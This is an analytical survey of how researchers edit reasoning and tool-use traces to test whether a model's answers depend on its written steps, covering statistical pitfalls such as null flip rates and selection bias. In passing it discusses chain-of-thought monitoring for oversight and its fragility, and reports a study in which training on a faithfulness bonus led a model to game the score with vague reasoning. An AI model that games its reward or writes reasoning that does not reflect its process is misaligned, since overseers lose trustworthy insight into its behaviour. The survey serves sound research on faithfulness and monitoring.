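# Validity Threats in Counterfactual Edits to Reasoning and Tool-Use Traces

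## What it means to edit a trace and watch the answer

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. The steps read like a person's working: the model restates the problem, computes something, sometimes goes back over the result, and then answers. The answer may not depend on those steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the answer just because it comes first in the text.

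Researchers test whether a model's final answer depends on its written steps by cutting, altering or adding a step and seeing whether the answer changes. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that if a model depends on what it has written, editing a step that matters for the solution should change the answer predictably. The same method applies to the calculations and searches that a model hands to outside software.

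### How a trace comes about

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary based on all the text so far. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The trace is all the text the model produces on the way to an answer.

Temperature controls how random each draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature T, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1 have probabilities of about 97.5% and 2.5% at T = 0.6, and as T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%. Most experiments keep some randomness. Lanham and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7, and *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan,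 Macar and colleagues, 2025) used 0.6.

Small random differences add up over a long trace, and an early "Wait" can redirect everything after it. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens. The study used ten mathematics problems that its model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so the model could answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Each trace is one sample from a distribution of possible traces, and Macar and colleagues argue that a single sample is not enough to support a causal claim.

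Many models also call tools such as a code interpreter. In *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a code snippet between two markers. At the closing marker, generation pauses while a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) runs the snippet, and the software pastes the printed result or error message into the text. The model then continues writing and can use that result. The trace is therefore one continuous text, written partly by the model and partly by an outside program. *ReTool* excludes the interpreter's output from the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, describes this exclusion as typical. Such training teaches the model to continue after tool outputs but not to write them.

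### Five edits to one short trace

Take an invented example. A hall has 14 rows of 23 seats, and 38 seats are broken. How many seats can people use? The model produces this trace:

1. There are 14 × 23 = 322 seats in all.
2. 322 − 38 = 284, so people can use 284 seats.
3. Let me check. 14 × 20 = 280 and 14 × 3 = 42, which makes 322, and 322 − 38 = 284.
4. Tool call: print(14*23 - 38)
5. Tool output: 284
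6. That agrees. The answer is 284.

Step 2 contains the first answer. Step 3 and the tool call in step 4 are verification steps, passages that appear to check earlier work. An experimenter can edit this trace in five ways.

| Edit | What the experimenter does | What the model then has in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Keeps steps 1 and 2, cuts the rest | A first answer and no check |
| Deletion | Takes out step 3 and closes the gap | A first answer, then the tool call |
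| Insertion | Adds after step 2: "But workers have since repaired 12 of the broken seats." | A false fact that would make the answer 296 |
| Replacement | Swaps step 3 for a version with a slip: 14 × 3 = 52, hence 332 seats and 294 usable | Two rival answers, 284 and 294 |
| Corruption of a tool output | Changes 284 in step 5 to 294 | A correct calculation that seems to have failed its check |

The prefix is the part of the trace before the edit, which stays in place. A continuation is the text the model then produces from a given prefix, up to its final answer. Some experimenters keep the original text that follows the edit, while others delete it and let the model continue. For example, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, alter a step, remove everything after it and sample eight continuations. Others stop the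 trace and add a cue such as "the final answer is" to get a forced answer.

*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox that keeps its variables and intermediate results between calls. Editing a tool's printed output does not change the sandbox, so a model that doubts the 294 in step 5 can run the code again and get 284.

All of this requires the raw trace, but some providers release only a summary. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction. In the example, the "let me check" passage could be the first thing cut. The model also never worked from the summary, so editing it would test nothing.

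### The question as a contrast between distributions

Counting what checks do in ordinary traces does not settle whether they matter. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first candidate answer on five mathematics benchmarks. Over 90% of these later passages did not change whether the answer was correct, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. This is strong evidence that checks rarely correct anything in normal use, but it does not show what the model would have answered without them, or what a check would have done had the first answer been wrong. Comparing traces that contain many checks with traces that contain few does not help either, because the paper found more of this behaviour on easier problems. The comparison would attribute to the checks an effect that comes from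 easier questions.

An edit avoids this by holding the question and the prefix fixed and changing only the step. The causal question then becomes: how does the distribution of final answers with the step differ from the distribution without it? For one particular answer, the difference is the average treatment effect, a term from the statistics of experiments in which the "treatment" is whatever the experimenter gives or withholds. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, apply it to single reasoning steps. In words, it is how much more often the model reaches the answer when the experimenter puts the step in than when the experimenter leaves it out or alters it:

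ATE = Pr(A = a | do(step in)) − Pr(A = a | do(step out))

Here A is the final answer and a is the answer of interest. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the step by hand instead of letting the model produce it. Suppose the model answers 284 in 96 of 100 continuations with the check and in 90 of 100 without it. The estimated effect of the check on the probability of answering 284 is then 0.96 − 0.90 = 0.06. One run of each kind would most likely have given 284 both times and shown no effect.

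The average treatment effect follows one answer at a time. If an edit left 284 at 90% but moved the wrong answers from 294 to 360, the effect on 284 would be zero although something had changed. Bogdan and colleagues therefore compare whole distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

The KL divergence is summed over all answers, where P is the distribution without the step and Q is the distribution with it. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. If every wrong answer in the example is 294, the KL divergence is about 0.034 with natural logarithms. Because it is never negative, it doesn't show whether a step helps or harms.

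Both measures are undefined until the experimenter decides what "without the step" means. Zhao and colleagues keep the sentence and change its numbers slightly. Bogdan and colleagues have the model write a different sentence in its place. A third option is to delete the passage. In the seats example, deleting step 3 tests whether the presence of a check matters, while changing its 42 to 52 tests whether the model uses what the check contains. A model could well be sensitive to only one of these edits.

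### Direct effects and effects through later text

A step can affect the answer directly, when the model uses it at the moment of answering, or indirectly, by changing what the model writes in between. Suppose the experimenter changes 322 to 332 in step 1. Leaving steps 2 to 5 as they are measures the direct effect. The text still contains 284 four times before the last line, so the altered figure has little chance to change the answer. If the experimenter instead discards everything after step 1, the model will probably compute 332 − 38 = 294 and go on from there. This measures the total effect, which also includes the edit's influence through later reasoning and any later check that catches the mistake.

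Bogdan and colleagues note that their method of resampling the rest of the trace gives the total effect. To get closer to the direct links between sentences, they also blocked the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, to one sentence at a time and measured how the token probabilities in each later sentence shifted. Across 20 traces, the two methods agreed modestly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.20, which rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure partly different things.

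*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for the whole chain of thought. It uses pairs of questions, such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan and whether Poseidon is similar to the god Neptune, and has the model reason about each. Changing the question while keeping the original reasoning measures the question's direct effect on the answer. Keeping the question while substituting the reasoning from the other question measures the indirect effect, which passes through the chain of thought. On a set of school mathematics problems, the indirect effect on ChatGPT's accuracy was 56 percentage points and the direct effect was 1. For GPT-4, the indirect effect was 21 points and the direct effect was 30. The stronger model's answers depended more on the question itself, so edits to its written reasoning had less effect.

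Tool use adds one more path. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of what a tool returns from the effect of calling it, since the call alone may make a model more confident in what it already favoured. To isolate the effect of the returned content, the experimenter keeps the call in step 4 unchanged and varies only the output in step 5.

### Necessity and sufficiency

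If removing a checking step leaves the answer unchanged, that doesn't show that the check does nothing. When the first answer is right, a good check confirms it, so the answer would usually have been the same without the check.

Causal theory distinguishes necessity from sufficiency. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. Courts consider this question when they decide whether an exposure was responsible for an illness. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither happened. In the same example, it is the chance that a healthy person who was never exposed would have fallen ill if exposed. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies sufficiency to models,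 defining a chain's sufficiency as the probability that it would produce the correct answer where another chain has failed.

Zhao and colleagues run two tests on a single step, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. The necessity test alters that step and leaves the earlier ones intact. In the seats example, this means putting wrong numbers into step 3 while steps 1 and 2 still give 284. The sufficiency test first puts small numerical errors into all the earlier steps, so that steps 1 and 2 might now give 312 and 274, and then compares the correct check with an altered one. If the model answers 284 with the correct check and 274 with the altered one, the check can be enough to produce the right answer despite the earlier errors. In one of their illustrations, a model still gives the wrong answer when a correct self-check follows such errors.

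For a verification step the sufficiency test is the more telling of the two, because it creates the situation that a check is for.

### What is at stake

Feng and colleagues report that the model they developed learned during training to correct its own code, and they call this a sign of an "aha moment". But *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined what two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, wrote after reaching an initial answer, and found that the verification mostly repeated the earlier reasoning and added little new diagnostic information. A passage can be worded like a check without checking anything, and a reader cannot tell from the wording whether it does.

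Oversight is also at stake. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, proposed that developers monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought for signs of intent to misbehave, and cautioned that this opportunity may be fragile. The practice has since spread. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning text, and reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

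A monitor that reads a model's written steps may get a misleading picture if those steps do not influence what the model does. Edits test for that influence, and Li and colleagues insist that this is separate from testing the monitor. In one of their studies, a jury of three language models judged analyses of software vulnerabilities, with access to the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model under study, the jury's exact accuracy was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by marking every analysis correct.

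Several things can distort the comparison between an edited run and a reference run. The edit may insert text that the model would not plausibly have produced from that prefix (off-policy text) instead of text it could have produced (on-policy text). A cue that forces an answer, or the rule that extracts the answer from the output, may create or hide a difference. The model may repair the damage in later steps. The rest of the trace may contain the same information as a deleted step, or the probability of one answer may already be so high that a later step can hardly raise it (saturation). Researchers may have selected traces that are unusually easy or hard to disturb. Finally, because outputs are sampled, some answers differ between runs even without an edit, and the share that do is the null flip rate.

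## The first truncation and inserted-mistake tests

Many later experiments with edited traces adapt four tests that Lanham and colleagues ran in 2023. They wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process that led to the answer. They could not observe that process, so each test aimed to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful.

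Most of the experiments used a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned as a helpful assistant. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight sets, and the researchers sampled 100 traces per question. The traces averaged only four sentences. After each trace, the researchers asked for "the single, most likely answer" and recorded the model's probability for each answer letter. Even the reference answer therefore follows a cue, though only after the complete trace.

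### Four edits and what the model did next

In the early-answering test, the researchers first removed all the reasoning, then cut the trace after each sentence in turn, and each time asked the model to answer immediately. The shortened traces contained only the model's own words.

In the adding-mistakes test, a separate base model, without the assistant fine-tuning, rewrote one sentence of the trace to introduce an error. The researchers deleted everything after that sentence, let the original model finish reasoning, and then asked for the answer. They judged at least 80% of the rewrites to be plausible mistakes.

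The other two tests check whether the trace helps the model in ways that a reader could not see in the text. A model might encode information in its choice of words, so the researchers had a language model paraphrase the opening sentences and the original model continue from there. The paraphraser did not see the question, so it had no incentive to steer towards the right answer. A model might also benefit just from having more tokens to compute over, so the researchers replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

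| Test | Who writes the edit | What the model does next | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Nobody; the trace just stops | Answers at once | Answer with the full trace |
| Adding mistakes | A base model | Resumes reasoning, then answers | Answer with the original trace |
| Paraphrase | A language model that cannot see the question | Resumes reasoning, then answers | Accuracy with the original wording |
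| Filler text | The researchers, with dots | Answers at once | Accuracy at different lengths of filler |

Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly all tasks, which is fair evidence that the benefit does not come from coded wording. The filler dots brought no gain, but this result is weaker evidence because accuracy fell slightly on some tasks and the researchers suspected that the model had never seen such strings in training. A model might be able to use extra tokens of a more familiar kind.

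### From a curve to a score

For early answering, the researchers plotted how often the model kept its original answer against the percentage of the trace it had seen. The area over the curve (AOC) is the region between this curve and the 100% line, as a fraction of the whole plot. If no cut changes the answer, the curve stays at 100% and the AOC is 0. If the answer depends entirely on the last sentence, the curve stays low until the end and the AOC is high.

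Suppose a set of four-sentence traces keeps the original answer 40% of the time with no reasoning, then 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the time as each sentence comes back. The gaps to the top line are 60, 50, 30, 10 and 0 points. The average gaps over the four quarters of the plot are 55, 40, 20 and 5, and their mean is 30, so the AOC is 0.30. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a companion study, used this method, known as a trapezoidal sum. Because traces differ in length, Lanham and colleagues computed one area for each length and took a weighted sum:

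AOC = Σ wₙ × AOCₙ

Here wₙ is the share of traces with n sentences. The adding-mistakes score works the same way, except that the horizontal axis shows how much of the trace came before the mistake.

| Question set | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (civil-service logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
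| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on the three school-science sets and more than 60% of the time on AQuA. AOC scores are weak evidence of whether reasoning helps, because reasoning barely improved accuracy on LogiQA, which has the second-highest AOC.

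To compare models of different sizes, the researchers used only the leftmost point of the curve, which shows how often a model gives the same answer with the full trace and with none. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, where the researchers could set the difficulty, the two answers matched more often as models got larger and as the sums got easier. The researchers concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

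A simpler explanation is that larger models need the reasoning less. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) object in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* that the conclusion depends on treating after-the-fact reasoning as less faithful. They found that scores of this kind largely track a model's accuracy.

### What an unchanged answer is supposed to show

The inference behind both AOC scores is that if further steps no longer move the answer, the model had already settled on it and wrote those steps after the fact. Lanham and colleagues hedge this themselves. After-the-fact reasoning can still be faithful, they note, and reasoning that does affect the answer can be unfaithful. Several assumptions have to hold before the inference gets even that far:

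- The forced answer reflects what the model had settled on at the cut, and the cue did not create it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), which uses an early-answering test with no reasoning at all, warns that asking for "only the answer" may trigger different processing.
- The model cannot do the missing work silently. In the seats example, a model cut off after "14 × 23 = 322" may subtract 38 without writing it down. The answer stays at 284 although the model used the step.
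- The model does not repair an inserted mistake. If it does, the original answer comes back and the test counts the reasoning as ignored.
- The inserted sentence is really wrong, and wrong about something the answer depends on.
- Nothing except the edit changes the answer, not even sampling noise.
- The answer options are fine enough to register the effect.

The last assumption fails easily, as an example from the original paper shows. The question says that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct option is 7.2%. The base model changed 24% to 20%. The original model followed the error and got 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The researchers say that the model often takes the closest option in such cases, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded an unchanged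 answer and counted the reasoning as ignored, even though the error had changed the calculated result.

### Two continuations, two quantities

Early answering and adding mistakes are both reported as AOC on the same scale, but they measure different things because the model does different things after each edit. Early answering estimates how often the model can already give its eventual answer from a correct but incomplete prefix, while adding mistakes estimates how often an inserted error persists through the rest of what the model writes.

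A model that is poor at silent arithmetic but checks its written work thoroughly would score high on early answering, because cutting its reasoning short changes its answers. It would score low on adding mistakes, because it finds the mistakes and its answers stay the same. A model that does silent arithmetic easily but copies written figures forward without checking them would get the opposite scores. Neither score alone is enough to determine which model relies more on its reasoning.

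The two scores ranked the eight question sets almost identically in the 2023 results, so they are related. But adding mistakes gave the higher score on all eight. Part of that gap may be noise, since only the mistake test samples new reasoning, and the AOC does not subtract the changes that resampling alone would have produced.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a larger divergence between the two measures when they compared ways of prompting one model on 1,200 questions. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, sensitivity to truncation was 10.8 and the model changed 9.6% of its answers after a mistake was inserted. When the model instead split each question into subquestions and answered them one by one in the same text, sensitivity to truncation was similar, at 11.7, but the share of answers changed by a mistake tripled to 28.7%.

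Researchers still report the truncation and inserted-mistake tests together. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses both as faithfulness metrics. Its truncation test forces the model to answer at each cut, while its inserted-mistake test lets the model continue after the mistake.

### How the scores fare against other evidence

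Lanham and colleagues named the lack of any ground truth as a key limitation. Later work has tried to supply some.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tests metrics on cases where the faithful explanation is known. The researchers gave two copies of a model different false facts, such as that Rihanna is a researcher or that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one copy is unfaithful to the other. A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher. All seven metrics tested, including early answering and adding mistakes, often failed to beat a random baseline. The researchers constructed the explanations used in the main experiments, so the metrics might perform differently on text the models generate themselves.

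Two measures of faithfulness can also be uncorrelated. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measured how often a model was already confident of its answer halfway through the trace, which is closely related to early answering. It compared this with a measure of whether the model settles on an answer internally at the same point as the text reaches it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.048 across 56 combinations of model and benchmark.

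Human judgement offers another standard. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The experts looked for visible signs such as skipped steps or one-sided justification, discussed disagreements, and discarded cases they couldn't resolve. The benchmark then measures how well eleven automatic methods reproduce the labels, using Cohen's kappa:

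κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. For example, early answering agreed with the experts on 29.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's traces on the logic questions. The reported kappa of −0.146 implies that the agreement expected by chance was about 38%. The table gives kappa multiplied by 100, with early answering first and adding mistakes second.

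| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | −10.7 / 12.3 | −14.6 / 21.6 | 2.3 / 29.6 | 12.5 / 6.1 |
| Misconceptions | −10.2 / 9.7 | −10.5 / 18.7 | −0.8 / 32.1 | 38.8 / 30.1 |
| Algebra | 33.7 / 54.0 | 8.5 / 10.7 | −5.4 / 42.1 | 13.4 / 29.9 |
| Biomedicine | 7.1 / 1.9 | 20.9 / 27.6 | −4.0 / 6.3 | 8.7 / −15.2 |

Early answering scores below zero in seven of the sixteen cells, and adding mistakes does so in one. The negative scores show that in many settings early answering gives no usable information about what the experts saw in the trace. They don't show that it reliably points the wrong way, because each cell rests on about 100 questions at most and a random classifier in the same benchmark scored anywhere from −21.2 to 6.5.

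A language model prompted to judge the whole trace did better, with kappas between 30.0 and 58.8 on the logic questions. Its prompt described the kinds of unfaithfulness the experts were looking for, so some of that agreement comes from shared criteria.

### Wrong answers as a detector

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, audited these labels and found that the crude rule of calling a trace unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong does surprisingly well. They measured this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful trace gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give the faithful trace the higher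 score.

The rule does better than chance because 233 of 340 unfaithful traces (69%) ended in a wrong answer, compared with 281 of 963 faithful traces (29%). For a yes-or-no rule, these rates give an AUROC of (1 + 0.69 − 0.29) / 2, or about 0.70. The audit reports 0.696 on the 633 traces for which every metric was available, and no purpose-built metric scored higher. The rule can't be deployed as a monitor because it needs the answer key, but a faithfulness metric ought to outperform it.

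The metrics based on edits did worse than chance when read as intended. One deletes each step in turn and averages the change in the probability of the final answer; its AUROC was 0.349. Another, closer to early answering, averages how far the answer distribution moves from one prefix to the next; its AUROC was 0.374. Traces that the experts considered unfaithful tended to look more dependent on their steps. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has actually solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is removed, while a justification built around a given answer no longer supports that answer. On this account, the metrics detect how much the answer depends on the text, which is not what the experts were labelling.

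The experts in the audit probably knew which answers were wrong, which may have influenced their labels, and the 69% figure drops to 52% under the counts in the original benchmark paper. The inversion for step deletion is better supported. It was strongest among correct answers, at 0.333, so correctness cannot explain it there. It also appeared in a separate set of traces where a hint had moved the model from a wrong answer to the right one but the trace did not mention the hint. This second test is not fully independent, because the comparison traces came from problems the model could solve unaided, where deletions should matter little.

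### What happens when the score becomes a reward

A metric that tracks something other than its target can do more damage in training, where the model learns to raise the score. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, on logic and number puzzles. Some runs used only an outcome reward, given for a correct final answer. In others, correct responses also earned a bonus based on a test of the reasoning. For the early-answering bonus, the researchers kept the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the reasoning steps and forced an answer at each cut. The bonus was the fraction of cuts at which the forced answer differed from the original.

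Traces averaged 1,890 tokens under the outcome reward and 350 with the early-answering bonus. A judge model rated 41% of the steps in the shorter traces as informative, compared with 52% under the outcome reward, and only 27% of the shorter traces explicitly derived their answer. Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles was 34.2% with the bonus, 41.8% under the outcome reward, and 37.0% before any training.

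The seats example shows how bad reasoning earns the bonus. Suppose a five-step trace restates the problem, computes 322, computes 284, checks it and answers. If the model is forced to answer after no steps or one, it probably guesses wrong. After two steps it can do the last subtraction without writing it out, and after three or four the answer is already written. Two of the five forced answers therefore differ from the original, for a score of 0.4. If the trace is instead four vague sentences followed by "The answer is 284", every forced answer is a guess, so nearly all of them differ and the score approaches 1. Useful intermediate results lower the score because they let the model reach the answer early. A check written after the answer also lowers it, because it adds a point where truncation doesn't change the answer.

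The bonus can outweigh a loss of accuracy. Suppose a correct response gets 1 point plus a bonus of up to 1, and an incorrect response gets nothing. Informative traces that are right 42% of the time and get a bonus of 0.2 when right average 0.42 × 1.2 = 0.50 points. Vague traces that are right 34% of the time and get a bonus of 0.8 when right average 0.34 × 1.8 = 0.61, so training favours the vague ones.

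Yu and colleagues propose shuffling the steps instead of cutting them, and rewarding traces when shuffling makes the answer less probable. With this reward, traces stayed long, at 1,762 tokens, and accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles rose to 46.8%. But the model also followed misleading hints more often than under any other reward. A shuffled derivation is also off-policy text, so the answer's probability could fall partly because the text looks odd.

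The adding-mistakes bonus rewards the model when an inserted error carries through to the final answer, so a model that catches the error gets no bonus. After training with this bonus, 12% of traces contained self-correction phrases such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% under the outcome reward.

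## How many answers change when nothing is edited

The share of answers that change after an edit means little without the null flip rate, which is the share that differ between unedited runs. If both are 30%, the experiment has found no effect.

### Two runs on the same problem

Suppose a model gives answer a with probability pₐ. Two independent runs both give a with probability pₐ². They agree on some answer with probability Σ pₐ², so:

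null flip rate = 1 − Σ pₐ²

If the model answers 284 in 80% of runs and 294 in the other 20%, two runs agree with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and differ 32% of the time. If the wrong 20% is instead spread evenly over ten answers, two runs differ about 36% of the time.

For a set of problems, the experimenter has to calculate the null flip rate for each problem and then average the rates. Suppose a model always solves half the problems and solves the rest 60% of the time, so it is right 80% of the time overall. If each problem has only one possible wrong answer, the model's null flip rate is 24%. Calculating it from the overall accuracy would give 32%, which is too high.

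Subtracting the null flip rate from the observed flip rate isn't quite enough, because the edited runs have a distribution of their own. Call it q. An edited run and a reference run differ with probability 1 − Σ pₐqₐ. If an edit raises the share of 284 from 80% to 100%, this comes to 20%, which is less than the null rate of 32% although the edit has clearly done something. The comparison works if it uses the null rates of both arms:

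1 − Σ pₐqₐ = ½[(1 − Σ pₐ²) + (1 − Σ qₐ²)] + ½ Σ (pₐ − qₐ)²

In the example, the two null rates are 32% and 0%, so their average is 16%, and the excess is 4 points. The excess is zero only if the two distributions match. Estimating the excess requires at least two runs in each arm, and many experiments have only one.

Measured null rates vary a lot with the task and the settings. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had four models answer 902 school mathematics problems twice, in 6,596 wordings. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed. These figures include only changes between right and wrong, not switches from one wrong answer to another.

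The same study also compared repeated sampling with rewording. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B gave conflicting answers in 6.6% of repeated samples at a temperature of 0.7. The rate was 17.2% when the two samples answered different wordings of the same question. If wording matters as much inside a trace, rewording a step will change some answers even when the step's meaning stays the same.

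### Keeping only the correct traces

Experimenters often keep only traces that ended in a correct answer, so that they can test whether an edit makes the answer wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem 70% of the time, and the experimenter deletes the whole of a correct trace and lets the model start again. The new run fails 30% of the time. The deletion seems to have caused these failures, but the experimenter has only asked the same question twice. This is regression to the mean. Cases picked for a good result tend to do worse the next time, because the luck that got them picked does not carry over.

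When problems differ in difficulty, the chance that a success repeats is E[A²] / E[A], where A is a problem's solve rate and E is the average over problems. Faghih and colleagues derive this for repeated attempts in different wordings, and the same algebra holds for repeated runs of one wording. If half the problems have a solve rate of 90% and half 50%, the chance is 0.53 / 0.70, or about 76%. After a restart, 24% of the kept traces then fail instead of 30%, because more of the kept traces come from the easy problems.

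Taking a majority over several continuations helps less than one might expect. With eight continuations per edit, the number that von Recum and colleagues use, a natural rule is to call the model robust if at least five are correct. At a solve rate of 70%, a model that is merely starting again fails this rule with probability:

Σ (k = 0 to 4) C(8, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁸⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.19

Here C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the eight continuations are correct. The table gives the background for other solve rates, assuming each problem has only one wrong answer.

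| Solve rate | Two runs differ | A correct trace fails when rerun once | Fewer than five of eight reruns are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 80% | 32% | 20% | 6% |
| 70% | 42% | 30% | 19% |
| 60% | 48% | 40% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 64% |

The background rate also depends on where the experimenter cuts the trace. A prefix that already contains the right result will nearly always lead to it again, while continuations from a short prefix vary more. Restarting therefore causes more failures after early cuts, which can make early steps look more important than late ones. A resampling baseline, made of fresh continuations from the same unedited prefix, measures how much of this difference comes from restarting alone.

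Selecting samples by correctness can bias results even when no answer is sampled. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, kept only samples with correct final answers, 100 per task. They corrupted one step, removed the later steps and read the model's preference for the correct answer directly from its token scores, which avoids sampling noise in the final answer. But the clean traces were selected for correct answers and the corrupted versions were not, which tends to exaggerate the drop between them. Selection can't explain their result on a logic task, where corrupting the reasoning made the model Gemma favour the correct answer more, because it biases the comparison in the opposite direction.

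### Truncation that seems to correct wrong answers

The same bias appears in reverse when an experimenter starts from wrong answers. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solve MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They kept the first 75%, 50% or 25% of each trace and added a cue that the model had enough information to answer. Some wrong answers became right, and a larger share did so when more of the trace was cut. The researchers attribute this to overthinking, in which unnecessary steps had led the model to a wrong answer.

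The paper reports no rerun of the complete traces for this experiment, although it repeats two of its later benchmarks ten times. Its inference temperature is 0.6, so a second full run would have corrected some wrong answers too.

An invented example shows how many answers could change. The model scores 92% on MATH500, which leaves about 40 wrong answers. Suppose it always solves 400 of the problems, solves 80 of them 70% of the time and solves the last 20 only 20% of the time. It then gets 460 right on average. Of the 40 wrong answers, 24 come from the middle group and 16 from the hardest. A complete rerun corrects on average 70% of the wrong answers in the middle group and 20% of those in the hardest, or 20 in total. Half of the wrong answers therefore become correct without any truncation, while about 4% of the correct answers become wrong.

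Regression to the mean could also explain why deeper cuts corrected more answers, since a shorter prefix contains less of the reasoning that went wrong. But a truncated run may not do as well as a full rerun, because it has less room to solve the problem. The experimenter could separate the explanations by letting the model continue normally from each cut and comparing those answers with the ones after the cue. If the cue corrects more answers, that would be evidence for overthinking.

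Han and colleagues also conclude that limiting the reasoning appropriately improves overall accuracy. By their own numbers, though, the 50% cut must have lowered it, because about a quarter of the originally correct answers (roughly 115) were lost and only about 40 answers had been wrong to begin with. At the 75% cut, where over 90% of the correct answers stayed correct, accuracy could have risen or fallen. The pilot is decent evidence that many problems don't need the whole trace, but weak evidence that the later steps do harm.

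### Estimated KL divergence under no effect

The KL divergence that Bogdan and colleagues use compares two answer distributions, each estimated from a limited number of continuations. Even if a step has no effect, the two samples will differ a little, and because KL divergence is never negative, these differences don't cancel out over many steps.

The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Let p̂ₐ and q̂ₐ be the shares of answer a in n and m continuations that all come from the same distribution p. When the differences are small:

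KL ≈ ½ Σ (p̂ₐ − q̂ₐ)² / pₐ

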